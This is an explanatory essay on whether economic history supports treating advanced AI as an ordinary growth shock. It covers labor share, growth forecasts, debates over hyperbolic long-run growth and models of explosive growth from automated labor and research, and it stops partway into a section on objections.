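# Does economic history support treating advanced AI as an ordinary growth shock?

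## What does it mean to call AI an ordinary growth shock?

Economists usually judge a new technology by comparing it with older ones, such as steam power, electricity and computers, for which they have decades of data on production and wages. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, places artificial intelligence (AI) in this series. On that account, AI is probably a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses, raises productivity throughout the economy and often brings a new method of invention. Earlier technologies of this kind made people much richer over several generations without ending paid work or private property.

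It is disputed whether the comparison still holds for advanced AI, meaning AI systems, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all the work people do for pay. As an ordinary growth shock, advanced AI would raise output, but growth rates would stay near their modern range, human labor would keep its value, and property and markets would continue. Forecasters disagree widely about growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts for the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent of extra growth a year. It traces the gap to different views about which tasks AI can take over, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can also do the inventing.

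### Output, capital and who gets the income

Output is the total goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. The standard measure is gross domestic product (GDP). Dividing GDP by population gives output per person, which is close to average income. If a country's population and output both double, the economy has grown but its people are no richer on average.

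Capital is the equipment, buildings, software and other assets used in production alongside labor. Economists use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, to separate better methods from an increase in machines or hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains it with three firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's labor productivity (output per hour worked) is five times Alice's, but their total factor productivity is equal because they spend the same amount on inputs and dig the same distance. Carlos digs a mile and a half a day with the same crew and machine as Bob, and the extra half mile is a gain in total factor productivity.

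All of Alice's spending on these inputs goes to workers, and only a fifth of Bob's does. Switching from Alice's method to Bob's removes eight jobs and adds nothing to output. The labor share is the same kind of ratio for a whole country, the part of national income that goes to people for their work and not to owners of capital or land. In the American nonfarm business sector, it fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) reports 52.8 percent for the next quarter, the lowest figure since the official series began in 1947. AI cannot be the main cause of this decline, because most of it came before anyone was selling language models. The share was still 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

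A property right is a claim, which a court or another power will enforce, to use something, keep others away from it, and sell it or draw income from it. Expropriation means taking property from its owners without their consent and without full payment.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that AI is an ordinary growth shock combines claims about growth, labor and property, and one can be true while another is false.

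The growth claim is that the economy will keep expanding at roughly its modern pace, which is about 2 percent a year for American income per person and about 3 percent for world output. Explosive growth is roughly ten times the modern rate. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the phrase for growth in world output above 30 percent a year. Several serious forecasts are for growth of about 10 percent a year, which would be neither ordinary nor explosive.

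The labor claim is that people can go on earning a living by selling their work. This does not require labor's share of income to stay stable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, total pay comes to 1.32 × 45/60, or 0.99 of what workers would have earned without AI. Workers as a group roughly break even, and practically all the extra output goes to owners of capital. But wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs end up 11.5 percent below their no-AI path, wages in all other jobs end up 34 percent above it, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

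That scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it falls well short of advanced AI. Full automation can be much worse for workers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of published estimates, includes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do every task within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. Everyone who wants a job still has one, but a worker earns only as much as a machine does for the same task. The labor claim can also fail, at least for a time, when growth is slow. Kishtainy recounts that in the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up only after the mid-nineteenth century.

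The property claim should distinguish the survival of the institution from the survival of holdings. A society may still have enforceable private property after a shock even though the previous owners or their heirs have lost what they owned. Writers who stress continuity tend to have the institution in mind. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that societies have absorbed every past disruption into new institutions. His cases include the Columbian Exchange, the mixing of peoples, crops and diseases after 1492. Markets and states survived it, but many of the people already living in the Americas lost their property.

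Growth models seldom test the property claim because they assume it. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets and list "political economy considerations" among the forces their framework omits. In GATE, the model from the research group Epoch AI behind the 30 percent forecast, a planner maximizes the welfare of one representative household, so nobody can take anything from anybody else. Yet the property claim matters most where the labor claim fails, since a person whose work has lost its value can live only on assets, gifts or state support.

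### Growth arithmetic

Percentage growth rates are hard to judge by feel, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the rate. Income that grows at a rate g for T years multiplies by (1 + g)^T, so reaching a multiple M takes a yearly rate of M^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years takes 4.7 percent a year. A tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate makes it a hundredfold. The table applies the formula to these and other rates from the debate.

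| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |

Growth will take time to speed up, and any delay means income must grow faster later to reach the same level. If income grew at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow at almost 25 percent a year for the next ten to rise tenfold by year 15.

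A change in the level of output is also easy to confuse with a change in its growth rate. A technology that makes an economy 10 percent more productive over a decade adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add no more than 0.71 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. AI Frontiers describes Korinek's figure of 18 percent as 25 times Acemoglu's, but that compares a single year's growth with a ten-year total. Korinek's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's when both are annual.

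Short-run growth figures also need careful reading. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. That rate is three months' growth scaled up to a year, and the previous quarter's rate was 2.2 percent.

### Acceleration or business as usual

In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, frames the dispute as a choice between two scenarios. The first is acceleration, in which AI agents learn to do most coding, better algorithms turn them into remote workers, and billions of them assist with research on chips, robots and medicines. Robots then take over physical tasks. Each round of automation yields ideas that make the next round easier, and growth rates rise substantially over about 25 years.

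The second scenario is business as usual. Over 150 years of automation, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet, American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970, on learning that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper, would have predicted another half century of 2 percent growth.

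The steady line has two possible explanations, though. Perhaps big inventions do not change the growth rate, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them. Jones raises the second possibility, under which AI would be the latest great idea to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer. Because the graph fits both explanations, it cannot by itself show that electricity mattered little or that AI will matter little.

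Jones does not pick one scenario, but calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. Jones expects tasks that still need people to delay any acceleration. Jones also expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Most economists lean towards business as usual. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 percent. The scenario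 described what AI could do and left respondents to judge how widely firms would use it, so a low forecast may reflect slow adoption as much as small effects.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of these economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. This is good evidence about economies that run on human labor, but weak evidence about one where machines could do nearly all the work, because no developed economy has ever had such machines.

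People who work on AI tend to expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and speaks of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who speaks of 30 percent or more. They also cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings over the decade would need only about 15 percent a year. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

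Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Some of the lowest forecasts, however, are not about advanced AI. Acemoglu's figure assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. Neither estimate covers what happens as the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent.

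### How to test a historical analogy

No economy has yet had advanced AI, so both camps argue from cases that resemble it in some respects. A past result carries over only if whatever produced it is still at work, so the first step is to identify that mechanism and check whether it would operate under the new conditions. The second is to count the independent cases, since five inventions that spread through one country under the same laws and with the same kind of workforce are closer to one case than to five. The third is to look for failures missing from the record, because the firms, trades and peoples that a shock destroyed leave less data behind than those that survived.

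In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that we should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they do. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. But their experience alone doesn't show that other workers have little to fear.

Jones explains that a job is a bundle of interdependent tasks. Radiologists, for example, do more than read scans. If machines take over three quarters of a job's tasks, the remaining quarter can become more valuable and wages can rise. Jones contrasts this with the case of Uber drivers. Once AI can do every task in a job, no tasks are left for the worker that could become more valuable, and pay falls. Advanced AI would by definition put nearly every job in the drivers' position, so the radiologists' experience is a reasonable guide to partial automation but a poor guide to full automation.

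The number of cases does not help much either, because this is one licensed profession over about ten years. Adding other hospital specialists would provide little independent evidence, since the same employers and similar rules shape demand for all of them. Choosing examples from occupations that exist today, such as radiology, also leaves out the ones that machines eliminated, such as hand-loom weaving. Kishtainy describes the hand-loom weavers of Manchester in the middle of the nineteenth century working 18-hour days on collapsing wages.

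## Has growth been speeding up for ten thousand years?

The longest record of economic growth covers the whole human economy since people began to farm. David Roodman, who studied it for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Growth is far faster now than it was in the Stone Age, but how it sped up is disputed. It may have risen gradually as the economy got bigger, in which case the steady 2 percent growth of the last 150 years could be a pause in a much older trend of acceleration. Or it may have jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, in which case there is no older trend to resume.

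### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it by multiplying a rough population figure by a rough income per person. Open Philanthropy's series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in total. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Using one income for nearly everyone is defensible because most people before 1800 lived in a Malthusian economy, where extra output led to a larger population and income per person stayed near a fixed level. But the early output figures are then little more than population figures multiplied by a constant, so they add almost no evidence beyond the population figures themselves.

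The population figures come from very few sources. For 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. DeLong (1998) built a widely used series of world output on Kremer's numbers, and *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also took its population figures from Kremer. Any agreement among these studies is therefore partly due to their using the same guesses.

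For dates after 200 BC, McEvedy and Jones could add up regional population estimates based on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. In a passage Open Philanthropy quotes, they joke that they have "not often" just "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Estimates of early world population differ so much that choosing one over another can reverse the finding that growth sped up. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million people and the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, the estimates that Kremer reprints run from 133 million to 300 million. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, growth sped up from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.061 percent a year between then and 1500. John Durand's estimates, which Kremer also reprints, are 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. Combined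 with McEvedy and Jones's 4 million for 10,000 BC, they imply that growth slowed from 0.043 to 0.035 percent a year.

### Did larger populations grow faster?

Kremer claims that for most of history the growth rate of population was proportional to its size, so that twice as many people meant twice the percentage growth. He suggests this happened because more people have more ideas, which lead to better methods of production that can feed more people.

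To test this, Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared population growth in each period with population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of growth a year. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if growth is proportional to population, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The slope barely changed when Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BC, and it was also clearly positive in three alternative population series.

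The 92 percent is less impressive than it sounds because a handful of modern observations dominate the calculation. Growth in Kremer's table never reaches 0.3 percent a year before 1700 and is close to 2 percent after 1950. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the figure fell to 62 percent, though the slope stayed at 0.50. Without that weighting, the relationship also loses statistical significance in samples that end with the decline of Rome, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, or the wars of the 17th century.

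Random errors in the data bias the results against Kremer. If a historian puts the population too low at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, and small populations appear to grow quickly. A shared bias would be more serious, since scholars who expected acceleration might have filled the gaps with accelerating numbers. Kremer answers that McEvedy and Jones had a different pattern in mind, in which population surges after a great invention and then levels off.

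Kremer's other test doesn't rely on ancient population figures. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and left their peoples almost without contact. If population drives invention, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
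|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of five regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 120.

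This is better evidence than the regressions because the regions were separate cases. But there are only five regions, and a large landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help its people regardless of their number. The model also fits the regions' population densities less well than it fits their order. When Kremer tuned it to match the Old World, it implied 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The tuning also required population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in the regressions.

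### A curve that reaches infinity

Proportional growth is one case of a more general equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or the population), s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, y^B is always 1 and the growth rate is s at any size, which is ordinary exponential growth, where every doubling takes equally long. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as Kremer claimed, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate still rises with size, but less than proportionally.

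If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage rate rises with the size of the economy and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The date is finite because the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. With B = 1, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by doublings of 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years. With B = 0.55, the doublings take 100, 68, 47 years and so on, for a total of about 315 years.

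In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population figures. They announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the equation to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The full version includes depreciation and random shocks, so an epidemic or a lucky invention can change all later output. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, while Kremer's estimate from population data up to 1960 was 1.22. At 0.55, an economy 100 times larger grows about 12.6 times faster (100^0.55).

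Most of the historical observations fall close to the middle of the fitted model's predicted range. The model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047 when run forward from 2019, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not expect infinite output and treats the result as a sign of the economy's direction. On his reading, growth could become much faster, most plausibly through AI, or the economy could collapse after destroying something it depends on, such as natural resources.

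The date of 2047 is much less reliable than the estimate of B. Without the shocks and depreciation, the equation has the economy reaching infinite size in 1/(B × growth rate) years. For that to happen 28 years after 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. At the actual rate of roughly 3 percent, it would take about 60 years. The dates differ because the model's growth rate is calculated from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate.

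### A few separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson fits the same history with a short series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) takes DeLong's output series, replaces the oldest figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence, and combines three exponential curves to fit the result.

| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
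|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Growth in each era is more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. The formula allows a sharp or a gradual change between eras, and the best fit has a sharp change to farming and a gradual one to industry. This fit has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola, partly because it has more adjustable numbers, which nearly always improve a model's fit.

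If the next era speeds up by a similar factor, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's methods date the change anywhere from 1976 to 2120. In a variant that sums four exponential curves, the next doubling time could range from about 18 days to 4 years. The forecast rests on only two changes between economic eras, plus a comparison with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson claims in the abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, and in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

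Fitted only to data up to 1900, the variant with four curves implied that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version with three eras, which Hanson prefers, implied 22-fold growth. That version has since overestimated growth. Its industrial era has output doubling every 6.3 years, or growing more than 11 percent a year, and its formula makes growth at the transition's midpoint in 2020 the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5 percent. World output actually grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. The forecast of a doubling in weeks therefore starts from an industrial growth rate that the world has never reached.

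### How much can the data settle?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, re-examined the evidence behind these curves, including archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed before. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Proportional growth fits the better-founded datasets slightly worse than the alternatives do. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. A single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

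Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population figures that stop at 1700. The plausible range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5. This includes zero, the value for steady exponential growth, so the data are compatible with steady growth before industrialization. Garfinkel added that the data are too poor for this result to be strong evidence for or against accelerating growth.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, but that the important question is whether B is above 0, since an economy with a B of 0.55 also heads towards infinity. He is right, so the general idea can hold even though Kremer's version fails. But Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 also includes 0, so the reply does not show that growth was speeding up before industry.

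Roodman's own checks also count against a smooth curve. After fitting the model only to data up to 1700, Roodman simulated many paths forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. In the same test for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Roodman concluded in an essay for Open Philanthropy that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and told Garfinkel that growth may well have sped up in episodes. Roodman does not think this removes the prospect of an explosion, since Hanson's eras also lead to one.

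The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth accelerated smoothly in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are nearly useless, because an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 can erase the apparent speed-up. But he argued that other evidence remains, since growth was faster under farming than under foraging and kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. He also argued that a model with several eras deserves more suspicion because it has more numbers to adjust.

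Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also make growth rise between 1500 and 1900, so data from those years cannot show which reading is right. Garfinkel considered farming and industrial societies too different for one equation to cover both. Pre-industrial economies got their energy from plants and muscle, moved goods no faster than wind and animals allowed, and did almost no organised research. Christiano objected that if many such differences changed at different times, the overall change would be gradual, unless something made them change together.

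Their disagreement is mostly about how far to trust a simple curve over historians' accounts of particular changes, and better statistical analysis of the existing data will not resolve it. World growth clearly rose for several centuries up to about 1960, but the claim that it rose steadily for the previous ten thousand years is a guess.

### Why the trend broke

Both sides accept that the acceleration stopped in the second half of the 20th century. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next one took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

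The usual explanation is that people began to have fewer children. For most of history, higher incomes led to more surviving children, and so to more inventors. In the 20th century, richer families chose to have fewer children, so rising output no longer increased the number of inventors in this way. Roodman reports that births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

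Kremer's fuller model accounts for the recent slowdown. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and eventually birth rates fall. Kremer knew about the fall in birth rates before building the model, so this is an explanation, not a successful forecast. The explanation does distinguish this slowdown from earlier ones, which came from wars, epidemics and collapsing states.

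Growth in income per person in the leading economies levelled off much earlier than growth in world output. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin contrasts the long acceleration of world output with income per person in the United States, the richest economy, which has grown at a steady 2 percent a year since the 1870s. World output growth kept rising until about 1960, partly because population growth rose from 0.8 percent a year at the start of the 20th century to 2 percent in the 1960s, and partly because more countries industrialised.

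AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* raises the question of whether growth used to speed up because the economy was getting larger or because the population was. The historical data cannot answer it, because the two moved together until modern times. If population was the cause, the slowdown is to be expected, and it might end if machines could do the work that additional people would have done.

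### Could the acceleration resume?

If growth did rise smoothly because extra output supported more people, advanced AI could restart the process by letting an economy turn extra output into machine workers. Even on that trend, with B at 0.55 and growth starting from 3 percent a year, growth would take about 55 years to reach 30 percent, by which time output would be about 66 times larger. Anyone who expects explosive growth within a decade or two must argue that machines would raise growth by far more than the old relationship between size and growth implies.

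In Hanson's view, the change could come with little warning, because a new era begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. In Hanson's example, a new era starts to show in 2041, when the world's growth rate is only 6 percent higher than before. That would turn 3 percent growth into about 3.2 percent. Within six years, unless it hits physical limits, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If Hanson is right, steady growth today is weak evidence that growth will stay steady.

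If the Industrial Revolution was a single transition, there is no repeating pattern to project, and Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than the smooth curve suggests. A forecast of explosive growth would then have to rest on what AI can do. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that a single transition would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth. But he argues that growth has moved to a much faster rate before, so a forecast that it will do so again should not face an unusually high burden of proof.

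That reply holds for the size of the change but not for its speed. On Christiano's list, the world growth rate rose about fortyfold, from roughly 0.1 percent a year in the doubling that ended in 1570 to almost 5 percent in the one that ended in 1975. A tenfold rise from today's rate would be smaller, but the earlier rise took about four centuries.

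## Why might machine labor speed growth up when past inventions did not?

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but not to add more people. Electricity and computers had to work alongside a human workforce that grew by a percent or two a year, however much firms invested. Advanced AI would remove this limit, because firms could buy more labor the way they now buy trucks. Standard growth theory implies that this could raise the growth rate itself.

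### The loop that falling birth rates broke

Kremer argues that growth in a Malthusian economy reinforced itself, because a larger population produced more ideas, and better ideas allowed the economy to feed more people. Ideas can have this effect because they are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once. One farmer can rotate crops without preventing the neighbors from doing the same. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents.

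After birth rates fell, ideas still raised output and output still paid for research, but the number of researchers could not grow faster than the population forever. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes researcher Tom Davidson's 2021 proposal that AI systems could make up for the missing growth in researchers. More ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

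### Why research has to keep growing

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Semi-endogenous growth models put this into one equation, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use in roughly this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

A is total factor productivity, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, for example because some duplicate each other's work. If φ is above 0, each 1 percent improvement takes more effort than the last.

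Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed. Technology keeps improving, so A^φ rises and the growth rate sinks towards zero. For growth to hold steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^φ, which means that λ times the growth rate of R must equal φ times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the main result of the theory:

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of R

A one-time doubling of research effort therefore permanently raises the level of technology, but growth speeds up only for a while before drifting back to its old rate. The same holds for a higher saving rate, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) notes for its version of the model. A country can raise the share of its people who do research for many decades, but not past 100 percent, so in the very long run growth depends on population.

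Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy as a whole from the same paper. At that value, doubling productivity takes almost nine times the research effort, and research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains productivity growth of only 1.3 percent a year.

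On this theory, inventions such as electricity and the computer kept growth from slowing but didn't raise its long-run rate, because they didn't make the number of researchers grow much faster.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the theory moderately well supported. It fits the acceleration under Malthusian conditions, the end of that acceleration when population growth slowed, and the failure of leading economies to sustain growth much above 3 percent. But the early acceleration is disputed, and economists already knew about the slowdown when they built these models. Erdil and Besiroglu also allow that institutions may matter more than the number of researchers.

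### When capital can do the work

The other half of the theory is about production. A common formula for an economy with human workers is Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23), because each worker can use only so many machines. Each round of investment adds less than the one before, until new investment mostly just replaces worn-out capital.

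If machines can do all the work, K includes the workers, and doubling K doubles everything needed for production. Output becomes

Y = A × K

If the economy saves a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital each year to wear and obsolescence, capital changes by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = sA − δ

With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the economy grows 3.3 percent a year if annual output per unit of capital (A) is 1/3, and 20 percent if A is 1. Growth of 30 percent requires an A of 1.4.

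A now measures yearly output per dollar of capital. If A is 1/3, it takes three dollars of machines to produce one dollar of output a year, which is close to the present American ratio. If A is 1, a machine produces output worth its own price in a year. Full automation by itself therefore does not guarantee explosive growth, because an economy with expensive robots could run without human work and still grow at an ordinary 3.3 percent.

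The larger change is that under full automation, a one-time improvement in technology (A) raises the growth rate permanently, because every later round of investment yields more. With human workers, the same improvement raises the level of output, but growth then settles back. If A starts at 1/3 under full automation and improves by 2 percent a year, output grows by 5.3 percent at first (3.3 from capital and 2 from technology), by almost 14 percent after 35 years, and by 30 percent after about 70. If A improves by 10 percent a year, growth reaches 30 percent in less than 12 years.

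### Machines that also do research

How fast technology improves depends on whether people or machines do the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. It shows that automating research could raise growth and, under some conditions, even make output infinite within a finite time. It also shows that a few tasks machines cannot do could keep growth modest, even when nearly everything else is automated.

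Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition for runaway growth as λ/φ + β > 1, where β is the combined exponent in the production formula on every input that an economy can buy more of. If the total is above 1, doubling those inputs eventually more than doubles output, so growth is hyperbolic. The table applies this rule with an exponent of 0.3 for capital and the estimate of 0.32 for research.

| Who makes goods | Who does research | Total | Long-run growth |
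|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.3 | Depends on population growth |
| People | Machines | 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62 | Somewhat faster, but still depends on population growth |
| Machines | People | 1 | Rises as technology improves, without reaching infinity at any date |
| Machines | Machines | 1 + 0.32 = 1.32 | Hyperbolic |

On these numbers, automating research alone is not enough, because people would still limit production of everything else. With full automation, the exponent β could drop from 1 to 0.68, for example because land or minerals were scarce, before the total fell to 1.

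However, the estimate of 0.32 is based on human researchers in an economy of human workers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for machine researchers. The condition also doesn't specify when growth would explode. In the example with technology improving by 2 percent a year, A roughly quadruples over the 70 years, and at 0.32 that takes about 75 times the initial research effort. An economy with machine researchers could eventually supply that much effort, but only a sudden jump in their number would make the explosion happen much sooner.

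### How cheap would machine workers have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require new technology. If machine workers are cheap enough, an economy can reach 30 percent growth by building more of them. In their model, output depends on labor and ordinary capital, and savings can buy either. Growth passes 30 percent if a machine worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is again the saving rate.

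The cost estimate for a machine worker starts from a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 chip prices, that cost about $15,000 per worker, and the required saving rate was 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, which is within the range of expert guesses, a machine worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

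The 20 percent saving rate also assumes no depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the required rate would double to 40 percent, which only some East Asian economies have reached. That case deserves more attention than they give it, since their own price estimate assumes a chip that lasts three years. They also leave out robots and the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. However, they expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. The cost of computing is also decisive in Robin Hanson's 2001 model, where growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40 percent.

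Their third argument, which they trust less, is that even partial automation could produce a large one-time rise in output, and that this would count as explosive growth if it came quickly.

### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections and judge five "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Several of the objections concern work that people would keep doing because AI was unreliable, the law required a human, or customers preferred one.

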